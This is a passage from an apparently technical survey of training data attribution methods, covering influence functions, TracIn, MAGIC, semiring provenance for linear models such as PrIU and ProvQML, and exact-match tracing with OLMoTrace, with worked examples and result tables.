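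*TRAK* shrinks the problem in another way. It trains several models on random subsets of the data and, for each model, computes the gradient of the log-odds of the correct answer on every example. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to compress it to a short list of numbers. TRAK then treats these numbers as the inputs of a linear classifier, uses a standard formula to approximate the effect of leaving out one example, and averages the results over the models. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), the leave-one-out formula adds negligible error. Treating the network as linear adds substantial error but still distinguishes very influential examples from uninfluential ones, though compressing the gradients too much can destroy this distinction. The paper's proofs apply only to models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they don't cover the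 large networks for which people mainly want TRAK.

### Following the training run

Since the classical formula sees only the end of training, another family of methods looks at the steps that led there. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which asks how much the loss on a test example fell whenever training used the example z. A step of size η on z lowers the test loss by roughly η times the inner product of the two gradients. The practical version adds this up over a few saved checkpoints:

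TracIn(z) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z_test, θₜ)·∇L(z, θₜ).

TracIn takes little compute because it doesn't require a Hessian. But the drop in loss during a step can differ from the effect of leaving that step out. For example, if the earlier single-number model starts at 0 and trains with step size 0.5 on two copies of the value 10, it moves to 5 and then to 7.5. The loss on a test value of 10 falls from 50 to 12.5 and then to 3.1. The ideal version of TracIn, which follows every step, attributes 37.5 of this drop to the first copy and 9.4 to the second. Yet training on either copy alone would move the model to 5, so removing either one has the same effect, 9.4. Averaging the credit over both possible orders would give each copy 23.4, its Shapley value.

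The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the ideal version almost certainly gives identical examples different scores, because it evaluates them at different parameters. The checkpoint version gives them the same score because it evaluates both at the same saved parameters, but it still measures progress during training, not the effect of removing an example.

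Unrolled differentiation estimates removal by carrying a change through all the later steps. Suppose plain gradient descent leaves z out of step t. The parameters immediately differ by ηₜ∇L(z, θₜ). To first order, each later step s multiplies that difference by I − ηₛHₛ, where I is the identity matrix and Hₛ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. After T steps, the change in behavior is approximately

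ηₜ ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θₜ).

With the two copies of 10, each later step halves the difference. Leaving out the first copy lowers θ by 5 at once and by 2.5 at the end, and leaving out the second lowers it by 2.5. Both values are exact. The classical formula is the special case in which training uses all the data at every step and settles at a unique optimum. The contributions of successive steps then form the series η(I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …), which sums to H⁻¹.

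Unrolling does not require convergence or a unique optimum. It also reflects the learning-rate schedule and when an example appeared in training, according to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024). Full unrolling is computationally demanding, so that paper's method, SOURCE, divides the training run into a few segments. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), SOURCE assumes that the gradients and the curvature are stationary and independent within each segment, which lets it replace thousands of individual steps with a short formula.

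Ilyas and Engstrom avoid these approximations in MAGIC. They fix the seed and the order of the data, so the finished model is an ordinary function of the example weights, and then differentiate through the entire training run. The algorithm works backwards from the gradient of the behavior at the final parameters. It loads the state before the last step, computes how the example weights in that step's batch affected the behavior through that step, and passes the gradient to the step before. Storing every state would take too much memory, so for a run of T steps the algorithm keeps about log T states and recomputes the others, using T + T log T training steps.

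MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on the image classifier. On a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, it reached 0.97 with a random 1% of the fine-tuning data removed, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also about the right size. Some of the gap between the methods may come from the test itself, since TRAK and EK-FAC do not follow any particular training run and can't predict effects specific to it.

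MAGIC becomes less accurate as more training data is removed, noticeably so at 20%, because even an exact derivative gives only a linear approximation, as it did with the mean of four numbers. It also needs a separate pass through training for each test question, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as the original run. A single pass predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data on that question. Chen and colleagues try to reduce the computation needed for many questions by recovering their derivatives together.

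Finally, training has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only a little. Many standard training setups are not smooth, so the derivative at one point is a poor guide even to nearby points. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary training steps first fixes this, but the method then cannot attribute anything to the data in those steps.

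### How errors build up along a run

Most trajectory-based methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers train nearly all modern language models with AdamW. This optimizer uses running averages of past gradients and of their squares to choose a separate step size for each parameter. Leaving out one example therefore also changes how the model responds to later ones. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived an unrolling formula that tracks both averages and compared it with the usual formula on four models trained with AdamW.

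The true effect came from repeating the run with one example missing from one step. They did this for 200 examples in each of two small image classifiers and 50 in each of two language models, and computed the rank correlation with the estimates:

| Model | Learning rate | Usual formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
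| Convolutional network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimizer helped everywhere, but the learning rate mattered at least as much for most of the models. Each step adds a small error from the straight-line approximation. These errors grow with the step size and accumulate until the end of the run. In the image classifiers, the AdamW formula ranked examples almost perfectly if they appeared just before the end, but much less well if they appeared early.

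This is worrying for pretraining, which takes far more steps than these runs did. Judging by the batch sizes and numbers of examples, none of them lasted more than about 100 steps, and the Llama run had 64. Deng and colleagues did find a formula that estimates the size of the error for each example without retraining. In the image classifiers, the estimates' rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so a user could at least tell which scores to distrust.

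They also used the scores to choose training data during a run, looking only a few steps ahead. For one image classifier, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 steps at 0.0001. A longer horizon captures more of an example's effect but accumulates more error.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

A derivative with respect to an example's weight should at least predict the effect of changing that weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They measured the behavior f as the average log-probability of suitable refusals to 300 such questions. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data of four language models, then labeled the highest-scoring 2.5% helpful and the lowest-scoring 2.5% harmful.

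In one helpful example, the prompt was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer was a refusal. In one harmful example, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the answer was a confident comparison.

They then deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept its questions and rewrote the answers, and retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order. Deleting and upweighting had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Trying other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the answers as refusals worked much better. This is the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined:

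| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

So the ranking did find examples that are good places to intervene. But this is odd evidence for influence functions, because the formula makes no prediction about rewriting an example, which gives it a new gradient. The formula only predicts the effect of changing the weight of the original example, and that prediction failed. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't cover rewriting, and they use the scores only to choose where to intervene.

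There are several possible reasons. Other examples may teach the same thing, so that deleting 2.5% of the data changes little. The estimates also have all the gaps that Bae and colleagues described. And the formula predicts a log-probability, while the experiment counted refusals, so a small shift in the predicted direction might not have changed the count.

A repeat of the experiment on refusing harmful requests, with OLMo2-7B, gave a similar but messier result. On HarmBench, a test of such refusals, upweighting the supposedly harmful examples raised the score from 0.841 to 0.863, and upweighting the supposedly helpful ones lowered it to 0.816. Both changes were the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting examples had large effects in the intended direction, but it didn't always matter which examples were rewritten. On another benchmark, rewriting the helpful examples to encourage compliance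 cut the score from 0.792 to 0.334, and rewriting random examples the same way cut it almost as much, to 0.346.

### Do the methods agree?

If several methods estimated the same quantity well, they would rank the training data similarly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on 35 models, fine-tuned from seven base models of up to 8 billion parameters on five tasks. Four methods use gradients. The other eight score a training document by its similarity to the test document, using the model's internal states, a separate embedding model, or shared words. For each model, the methods scored 1,000 random training documents.

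Different kinds of methods mostly produced different rankings, regardless of the base model. The rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding similarity was negligible. The correlation between plain gradient similarity and an influence function with an approximate inverse Hessian was also negligible, which is more surprising because both use the same gradients.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 (chance is 0.5) only when both methods were of the same kind. They interpret this as agreement that rank correlation does not capture, and suggest that a method could be replaced by one of the same kind that needs less compute.

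I̶t is not clear that it could.

The predictor's only input is the difference between two scores, and for each test document it can learn either to keep the first method's order or to reverse it. A method that ranked everything backwards would therefore count as an excellent predictor. If accuracy is high while the average rank correlation is near zero, the order is probably reversed for many of the test documents, and someone using only the less computationally demanding method would not know which ones. The study involved no retraining from scratch on altered data, so it can't show which method is right. Its results do mean that a list of "most influential" documents depends heavily on the method used to produce it.

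### From one example to a group

Even a perfect derivative covers only small changes to the weights in one particular run. Take the forty pages with the wrong date for the bridge. If their weights can take any value from 0 to 1, the earlier formula for forty copies becomes

F = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…(1 − w₄₀).

When all the weights are 1, the derivative of F with respect to each weight is zero. The sum of the forty derivatives therefore predicts that deleting all forty pages will change nothing, but F falls from 1 to 0.

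A high LDS does little to rule out this problem, because random removals almost never take out a whole group of similar pages. If each page has a 1% chance of removal, the chance of losing all forty is 1 in 10⁸⁰. A developer with MAGIC's derivative would know how slightly reducing the weight on any one page would change the outcome of this run, but would have to retrain the model without all forty to find out whether it would still say 1932.

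## Carrying provenance tokens through training

For linear regression, one can in theory carry provenance tokens through a training run as databases carry them through a query. Unlike a derivative, a provenance polynomial can handle large deletions, because setting forty tokens to 0 is as easy as setting one.

### Annotated matrices

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an example by a weight and adding up the results. The parcel model is the simplest case, with one feature and one weight. Gradient descent on such a model needs only matrix addition and multiplication, and Yan, Tannen and Ives (2016), in *Fine-grained Provenance for Linear Algebra Operators*, worked out how to track provenance through both. They started from the device for totals, in which p₁⊗20 attaches a token to a number, and attached tokens to matrices instead. Annotated matrices multiply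 by the rule

(p⊗A)(q⊗B) = pq⊗AB,

so joint use again multiplies the tokens. Sums remain formal expressions, as they do for totals. Negative numbers cause no trouble, because the minus sign belongs to the matrix and not to the token.

Wu, Tannen and Davidson (2020), in *PrIU*, applied this to training. They give each example its own token pᵢ. Let xᵢ be the column of the example's features, yᵢ its target and η the step size. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, one step of gradient descent becomes

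w ← (I − η Σ pᵢ²⊗xᵢxᵢᵀ) w + η Σ pᵢ²⊗xᵢyᵢ,

where I is the identity matrix, with annotation 1. The tokens appear squared because every product in the sums combines two pieces of the same example.

Wu and colleagues' own formula averages over a batch, so it also divides by the number of examples present. They fill in that number once the tokens have values.

### Two steps with two examples

Suppose the model has one weight, which starts at 0, and the step size is 0.25. One example has x = 1, y = 1 and token p, and the other has x = 1, y = 3 and token q. After one step, the weight is

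0.25p² + 0.75q²

(leaving out the ⊗ signs). The next step multiplies this expression by p² + q², and the result is

w = 0.5p² + 1.5q² − (p⁴ + 4p²q² + 3q⁴)/16.

With both tokens set to 1, w is 1.5, the same as in ordinary training. Setting p to 0 gives 1.5 − 3/16 = 1.3125, the same value as two steps of training on the other example alone.

For deletions, a token only needs to be 0 or 1, and both numbers equal their own squares. One can therefore add the law p² = p, which shortens the expression to

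w = 0.4375p + 1.3125q − 0.25pq.

This is the whole retraining function for the two-step run. The last term is an interaction between the examples, which a linear datamodel would have to drop. Database researchers already knew of polynomials that obey this law, and *PUG* (2018), a paper on a provenance system, lists them as Trio(X). Why-provenance also adds the law p + p = p, which would not work here because p⊗A + p⊗A would then equal p⊗A, and doubling a matrix would change nothing.

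Dropping the exponents from the original expression loses little useful information, because the expression does not correctly account for duplicate examples. In a database, one can substitute the number of copies of each record for its token. Here, setting p to 2 and q to 0 yields a weight of 1, but training on two copies of the first example yields 0.75. Because the tokens appear squared, the substitution gives the weight that four copies would produce.

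The expression also grows quickly. After t steps on n examples, it can contain every product of up to t factors, each the square of a token. That makes C(n + t, t) − 1 terms, where C(n + t, t) is the number of ways to choose t things from n + t. Two examples and two steps give the five terms above, while ten examples and 100 steps give about 47 trillion. The law p² = p reduces each term to a set of examples, so at most 2ⁿ − 1 terms remain. That is 1,023 for ten examples but over a quadrillion for fifty, and writing them down is no easier than listing the result of every possible retraining.

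One could store the expression compactly as the list of update steps, much like a circuit in ProvSQL. But evaluating that list with some tokens set to 0 amounts to retraining the model.

### Expressions that never settle

Wu and colleagues say an annotated expression converges if the matrix attached to each product of tokens converges. Their Theorem 2 states that, as training continues, the annotated weights can fail to converge even under conditions that make the ordinary weights converge.

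A single example is enough to show it. Take the one with x = 1, y = 1 and token p, and keep the step size at 0.25. After t steps, the weight is

w = 1 − (1 − p²/4)ᵗ.

When p is 1, this expression approaches 1, as it should. But when it is expanded in powers of p, the coefficient of p² is t/4, which grows without limit. After 100 steps the expansion begins 25p² − 309p⁴, and later coefficients reach hundreds of millions. At p = 1 these terms cancel almost perfectly, leaving a weight of about 1.

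Wu and colleagues' models also have a penalty on large weights, which makes each coefficient settle but doesn't solve the problem. With a penalty of 0.1 in this example, the coefficients approach 10, −100, 1,000 and so on. When p is 1, the series with those coefficients has no sum, although the weight itself settles at 0.91. Their proof therefore follows a term whose degree rises with the number of steps.

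By Theorem 3, the expressions do converge, in expectation over the random batches, if p² = p. In the example with one token, the weight becomes (1 − 0.75ᵗ)p, which approaches p. In general, this law lets each coefficient be computed by adding and subtracting the weights of retrained models, so every coefficient converges if training converges on every subset of the data. For example, the coefficient of pq is the weight from training on both examples minus the weights from training on each alone. For the two examples, the limit is p + 3q − 2pq. The argument is harder with random batches and a fixed step size, and Wu and colleagues' proof for logistic regression shows only that the weights stay within a fixed distance of their target.

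### What PrIU computes

PrIU, the system that Wu and colleagues built on this theory, saves the sums of xᵢxᵢᵀ and xᵢyᵢ for each batch while training on the full data. When a user deletes some examples, PrIU subtracts their terms from the saved sums and replays the training steps. This computes the retraining function's value for that deletion faster than retraining would, without writing out the polynomial that gives its value for every deletion.

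For linear regression, the replay is exact unless the saved matrices are compressed, which is optional. Deleting B from the parcel model with PrIU also removes B's share of the curvature, which the classical influence function leaves in, so PrIU would give the right price.

Logistic regression, which predicts a yes or a no, requires an approximation. If the labels are 1 and −1, example i pulls the weights in the direction yᵢxᵢ with strength f(yᵢwᵀxᵢ), where

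f(z) = 1 − 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Tokens can't pass through this function because it is a curve. Wu and colleagues divide the range from −20 to 20 into a million pieces and replace the curve with a straight line on each. Their method, PrIU, records which line each example used at each step of the original run. After a deletion, it reuses those lines, even though some examples might fall on different lines under the new weights.

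Theorem 5 bounds the expected gap between the resulting weights and those of real retraining by

O((Δn/n)Δx) + O((Δn/n)²) + O((Δx)²),

where Δn of the n examples are gone and Δx is the width of a piece. Since Δx is only 0.00004, the middle term matters most. It is 0.0001 when the user deletes 1% of the data and 0.04 when the user deletes 20%, in both cases times an unknown constant. So the approximation suits small deletions best, although it does not require the deleted examples to be few in number.

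Wu and colleagues tested this by corrupting some training examples, training a model, deleting the corrupted examples and comparing PrIU with retraining. These are the speed-ups for small deletions:

| Model and data | Speed-up over retraining |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, few features | up to about 100 times |
| Logistic regression on Cov (54 features), batches of 10,000 | up to about 23 times |
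| The same with batches of 200 | about 6 times |
| Logistic regression on CIFAR-10 (3,072 features) | about 2.6 times |
| Logistic regression on RCV1 (47,236 features, mostly zeros) | about 1.1 times |

The gain on RCV1 is small because ordinary retraining can skip the zeros in the data, while the compressed matrices that PrIU saves for dense data may have no zeros to skip. On CIFAR-10, PrIU also used about 34 times as much memory as retraining. The timings exclude the work of saving the sums, which is fair for someone who will try many deletions on one model but less so for someone who wants only one.

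With 20% of the data deleted, PrIU's models were exactly as accurate as the retrained ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because on HIGGS, which has two classes, both were right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. On Cov, both scored 48.8%, about what a model would get by always predicting the most common class.

The weights are better evidence. For logistic regression, the weights from PrIU's optimized version and the retrained weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.979, where 1 means they point in the same direction. An influence-function method, which Wu and colleagues had extended to groups of examples, scored between −0.04 and 0.74, though it was up to ten times faster. The comparison favors PrIU because it deleted a fifth of the data, which is a very large deletion for a method based on a derivative.

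### Where nonlinear functions stop the tokens

Wu and colleagues hoped that their work would lead to solutions for deep neural networks. These networks apply a nonlinear function after nearly every layer. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

Suppose the input to a ReLU is p⊗1 + q⊗(−2). Applying ReLU to each term separately gives p⊗1, which equals 1 when both examples are present. The correct output is 0, because 1 − 2 is negative. The results differ because ReLU does not commute with addition. With p² = p, the correct output can be written as p⊗1 + pq⊗(−1), but finding this expression required computing the output for all four subsets of the two examples, which tokens are supposed to make unnecessary.

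No rule of this kind can express ReLU or the logistic curve, because any expression built from finitely many additions and multiplications is a polynomial in its input. ReLU is flat on one side of zero and rises on the other, which no polynomial does. The logistic curve isn't a polynomial either, and its infinite power series converges only for inputs between −π and π.

The same limit applies to matrix query languages. *On matrices and K-relations* (2019) notes that queries can express negation if the language allows arbitrary functions on individual entries. For example, applying "x and not y" to each pair of entries subtracts one table from another, which positive queries cannot do.

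Even without nonlinear functions, depth makes the expressions grow rapidly. Suppose a model multiplies its input x by one weight, u, and then by another, v, so that its prediction is uvx. The update for u contains the product uv², and both u and v already carry tokens. The highest number of squared tokens in a term is 1 after one step, 4 after two, 13 after three and 29,524 after ten, compared with 10 after ten steps of linear regression. The law p² = p still limits the number of terms, but only to the number of subsets of tokens.

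One way around the obstacle is to leave the expressions unsimplified. Amsterdamer and colleagues treat a comparison between two annotated totals as a new token and evaluate it later. One could do the same with each ReLU of an annotated expression. The result would be correct for every subset, but it would contain a token for each neuron, example and step, and evaluating them would require retraining the network.

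The other way is to replace each nonlinear function by its slope. *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation* (2025) develops such a framework, in which annotations pass through a program as derivatives do. The numbers can come from a semiring, but the framework captures only "linearised" provenance, in the paper's term, because derivatives are linear. *Dual-Number Associative Arrays for One-Pass Provenance and Sensitivity* (2026) computes a value and its first-order information together in one pass, for tasks such as finding paths of limited length in a graph. For a neural network, this approach reduces to influence functions and unrolled differentiation, and it shares their errors for large deletions.

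### Logging every contribution

A system can also record what happened during training without trying to find a formula for it. *PROVQML* (Akinwale and Lee, 2026) does this for models trained inside a database. It writes the training loop as a recursive SQL query, which feeds each iteration's weights into the next, and rewrites the query to also save its intermediate results.

The ProvQML paper gives the example of a bank analyst whose manager suspects that a loan-approval model favors one racial group. The final weights can't show the analyst which past applicants caused any such bias. ProvQML saves two kinds of provenance that might help. Local provenance covers one iteration. For each training record, it contains the model's prediction, the record's contribution to the gradient and the total gradient. Global provenance collects the local provenance from all iterations.

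Akinwale and Lee prove that the rewritten query produces the same weights as the original and saves every contribution in a log. The log's size is the number of stored feature values times the number of iterations. A dataset on bicycle rentals with three features has about 52,000 such values, so 100 iterations produce a log of 5.2 million rows. Saving the log made training up to five times slower than in a system that keeps no provenance. Training on the largest dataset, with 29 million values, ran out of memory on the cluster before completing 100 iterations, but training on a quarter of that dataset finished.

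They write that such provenance can help identify influential records without retraining. But their experiments measure running time and do not test whether the log predicts the effect of deleting a record.

The example with p and q shows that it may not. In the first step, the examples add 0.25 and 0.75 to the weight. In the second, the weight is already 1, so p adds nothing and q adds 0.5. The log's totals are therefore 0.25 and 1.25. Here they are beside the derivative and the true contribution, which is the final weight from both examples minus the weight without the one in question:

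| Measure | p, 2 steps | q, 2 steps | p, 100 steps | q, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged contributions, added up | 0.25 | 1.25 | −24 | 26 |
| Derivative with respect to the example's weight | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| True contribution to the full set | 0.1875 | 1.0625 | −1 | 1 |

After 100 steps, the weight has settled at 2. From then on, p pulls it down by 0.25 at every step and q pulls it up by the same amount, so the totals keep growing although the model has stopped changing. Both totals correctly record the history of the run, but they are wrong by a factor of about 25 as predictions of what deleting an example would do. Another 100 steps would double the error.

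The log isn't enough to answer the deletion question because it contains only the gradients at weights the run reached. Without p, the weight after one step would be 0.75 instead of 1, and q would then add 0.5625 instead of 0.5. The log doesn't contain 0.5625. Computing it from q's features and target, and then computing the next update, would be retraining.

The bank's analyst could still use the log to answer a question about derivation, namely which applicants pushed the weight for race upward at iteration 40. To learn whether the model would treat the groups equally without those applicants, the analyst would have to retrain it, perhaps with PrIU's shortcut. ProvQML covers linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier. Akinwale and Lee leave neural networks to future work.

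### Using the algebra for part of the job

Many machine learning systems run ordinary database queries before or after the model, and the polynomials apply to those queries without approximation. For example, a bank might join a customer table to a transaction table before training. A training row made from customer record a and transaction record b has the polynomial ab, and deleting record a removes every training row made from it.

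Karlaš and colleagues (2022) used such polynomials to compute Shapley values for the original records. They avoided the difficulty of retraining by replacing the model with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives a new case the label of the most similar training rows. Training this classifier only requires storing the rows, and if one is removed, the next most similar row takes its place. Suppose the row closest to a new transaction has the polynomial ab and the label "fraud", and all the other rows are labeled "legitimate". If the classifier uses only the closest row, it predicts "fraud" exactly when a and b are both present. Records a and b each have a Shapley value of 1/2 for that prediction, and every other record has a value of 0.

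For several common kinds of preprocessing, this approach computes exact Shapley values in polynomial time, but they are exact only for the nearest-neighbor classifier. If the bank uses a neural network, the values are just a guess, because the network might generalize from transactions that look nothing like the new one.

Rain, a debugging system that Weiyuan Wu, Lampros Flokas and colleagues presented in 2020, handles queries that use a model's predictions. Suppose a company uses a query to count the customers a model expects to leave, and an employee complains that the count is too high. The provenance of the count shows which predictions it depends on and how. Each prediction is either "stay" or "leave", so the count changes in jumps and has no useful derivative. Rain therefore replaces each prediction with the model's probability that the customer will leave. For two customers with probabilities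 of 0.8 and 0.6, the count becomes 1.4.

This smoothed count can serve as the behavior f in an influence function. Rain then ranks training examples by how far deleting each one should move the count in the direction the employee asked for. For instance, if a deletion would lower the two probabilities by 0.1 and 0.05, the count would fall to 1.25. The query part of the calculation is reliable apart from the smoothing, but the training part has all the weaknesses of influence functions.

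A trained neural network is also a fixed computation, and *Extending Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks using Semiring Annotations* (Groudiev, Saha and Maniu, 2025) annotates it. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a method for explaining one prediction. It works backward from the output, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it in proportion to what they supplied. If two neurons supplied 3 and 1, they get three-quarters and one-quarter of the relevance.

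Groudiev and colleagues turn these shares into semiring elements and combine them with the semiring's addition and multiplication. The result marks each pixel of an image as relevant or not if the elements are true and false, and grades each pixel's relevance if they are confidence scores. The researchers use the results to mask the unimportant parts of images and to prune neurons from networks.

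This method can handle nonlinear functions because it takes each neuron's value from a completed run and doesn't compute what that value would have been otherwise. For the same reason, the annotations carry no guarantee about what would happen if a pixel changed. They also start from the pixels of one image and treat the network's weights as given, so they can show that a model recognized a plane by the blue sky around it, but not which training photos led it to do so.

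## Whether the source of the content is the cause of the behavior

Nobody can carry provenance tokens through neural network training, so a common substitute is to search the training data for text that matches or supports the model's output. A text search needs far less computation than an influence estimate, and people can read what it finds. But a document that supports an answer may not be where the model learned it.

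### Support and contribution

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "attribution" used in different research fields. Corroborative attribution finds documents that support an output, while contributive attribution finds training data that affected the output.

Corroborative attribution starts from a claim, which is a part of the output read in the context of the question. A source supports the claim if it contains the same words or a valid paraphrase, or if the claim logically follows from it. The source can be any document, whether or not the model trained on it. Because the definition does not refer to the model, the same documents would support the same answer from a different model.

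Contributive attribution compares the model with another trained without the source. Most methods measure how much the loss on the output changes. Worledge and colleagues also propose checking whether the new model's answer still implies the original claim. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If removing a source changes the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed. If the answer becomes "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute, even though the loss on the original wording may have changed a lot.

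In the bridge example, the old guidebook and the forty websites all support "1932", but none of them contributed on its own. The forty websites count as contributing only if one treats them as a single source. A large collection of history quizzes that never mentions the bridge might also have contributed, by teaching the model how to answer such questions.

### Why a match is weaker than where-provenance

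An exact-match text search resembles where-provenance, which records which cells a query copied a value from. But where-provenance follows the query's operations, while the search starts from the finished output. In the table of intelligence-agency employees, a search for "Paris" would return Nancy's city as well as Dave's and Magdalen's, although the query never copied Nancy's.

A model's output also need not be a copy. A model could calculate the moon's diameter by doubling a radius of 1,737.5 kilometers, even if no training document contained the number 3,475. Database queries can also create new values, such as totals, but how-provenance still records which inputs went into them. When a query copies a value, Cheney and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the source cells lie in records that appear in the why-provenance. No such theorem connects the documents that match a model's output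 with the data on which the output depends.

### Exact matches in trillions of tokens

The largest system for finding exact matches covers the OLMo models, whose training data is public. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds per response.

The search is fast because it uses a sorted index, which lists every position in the training data in dictionary order of the text that starts there. Suppose a response contains "built for the 1962 World Fair". Looking up the text from "built" onward finds where it would fit in the index. One of the two neighboring entries must share the longest possible beginning with it, so a single lookup finds the longest match from that starting point. The system does this for every starting point at once and discards matches that lie inside longer ones. It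 keeps those that are long or contain rare words, and shows up to ten documents for each.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output, as supporting evidence, or as a citation. A matching page may not support the output, because its writer may have quoted the sentence only to reject it.

Small changes in wording can hide a source from this kind of search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. Each new variable name breaks the match, and the short fragments that remain occur in many documents.

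Matches may also be missing from the part of the output that matters most, the decision. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the OLMoTrace method to moral judgments by the largest OLMo model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. Decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference. But even a match for a short decision would reveal little, since the same few words occur in many documents.

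### Text search and influence on facts

*TRAK* defines fact tracing as identifying the training examples that cause a language model to generate a fact. However, the usual test of a fact-tracing method is corroborative rather than contributive. It counts an example as correct if it supports the fact, even if the example didn't cause the model to generate it.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured support and influence separately in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages of web text and chose 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. For each fact, they retrieved ten passages with each of three methods. BM25 matches shared words and gives rare words more weight. Gecko compares the meanings of texts, which it represents as lists of numbers. TrackStar, their own method,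 compares gradients and is related to influence functions.

They recorded how often at least one of the ten passages supported the fact. They also computed the tail-patch score, here the average rise in the probability of the right answer after one more training step on a retrieved passage. They repeated the comparison on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, for which they already had a list of the sentences that supported each fact.

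| Method | Found support, Wikipedia | Tail-patch score, Wikipedia | Found support, web text | Tail-patch score, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77% | 0.41% | 85% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 79% | 0.31% | 83% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 50% | 0.90% | 52% | 2.11% |
| Listed supporting sentences | | 0.52% | | |

Text search was better at finding supporting passages, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that affected the model's output. Even the sentences on the list raised the probability less than the passages TrackStar selected did.

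Many of those picks were loosely relevant. For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, it was about another man named Alemayehu. For one Dutch poet's native language, the passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, from which a model could guess Dutch. Other picks were noise, such as a podcast announcement picked for the fact about where Cadillac was founded.

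The comparison favors TrackStar, though, because TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients at the finished model, and the tail-patch score comes from a gradient step on that same model. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, the finished model may already fit it so well that another step changes little. Chang and colleagues suspect that this happens with very common facts. Their experiment shows that the two rankings differ, but not that supporting passages mattered less during training. The difference also shrank as models grew and trained on more text.

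### Removing the supporting data

A more direct test is to remove the supporting text and retrain. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this with small GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They asked whether influence functions find the training data that has the property an output depends on, what else the functions rank highly, and which approximation works best.

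Researchers divided a corpus into sentences with a chosen property and sentences without it. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another only on the sentences without the property. If only the first model learned the property, it must have needed the removed sentences to do so. The researchers then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences were among those removed.

For four of the tests, the property was a grammatical pattern, such as "The boy hurt himself" rather than "The boy hurt herself". Each training sentence was scored by its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one, to separate the pattern from the topic. Removing the relevant sentences generally lowered accuracy in these tests. With the largest model, for example, accuracy on words like "anymore", which normally need a negative, fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

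Facts were much harder to remove. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the researchers deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both names. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one of the names, unless that name was too common. Of 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model had learned roughly 660, and the filtered model failed on only 261 of those. It may have got the others right from sentences that the filter missed, from the remaining mentions of common names, or by guessing from related facts.

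For the properties that did depend on the removed data, the results of the ranking varied widely:

| Property | Share of the top ten from the removed data, best influence method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions; words that need a negative | up to 51% |
| "Himself" or "herself" | 30% |
| Facts | 35% on a general corpus, 26% on Wikipedia |

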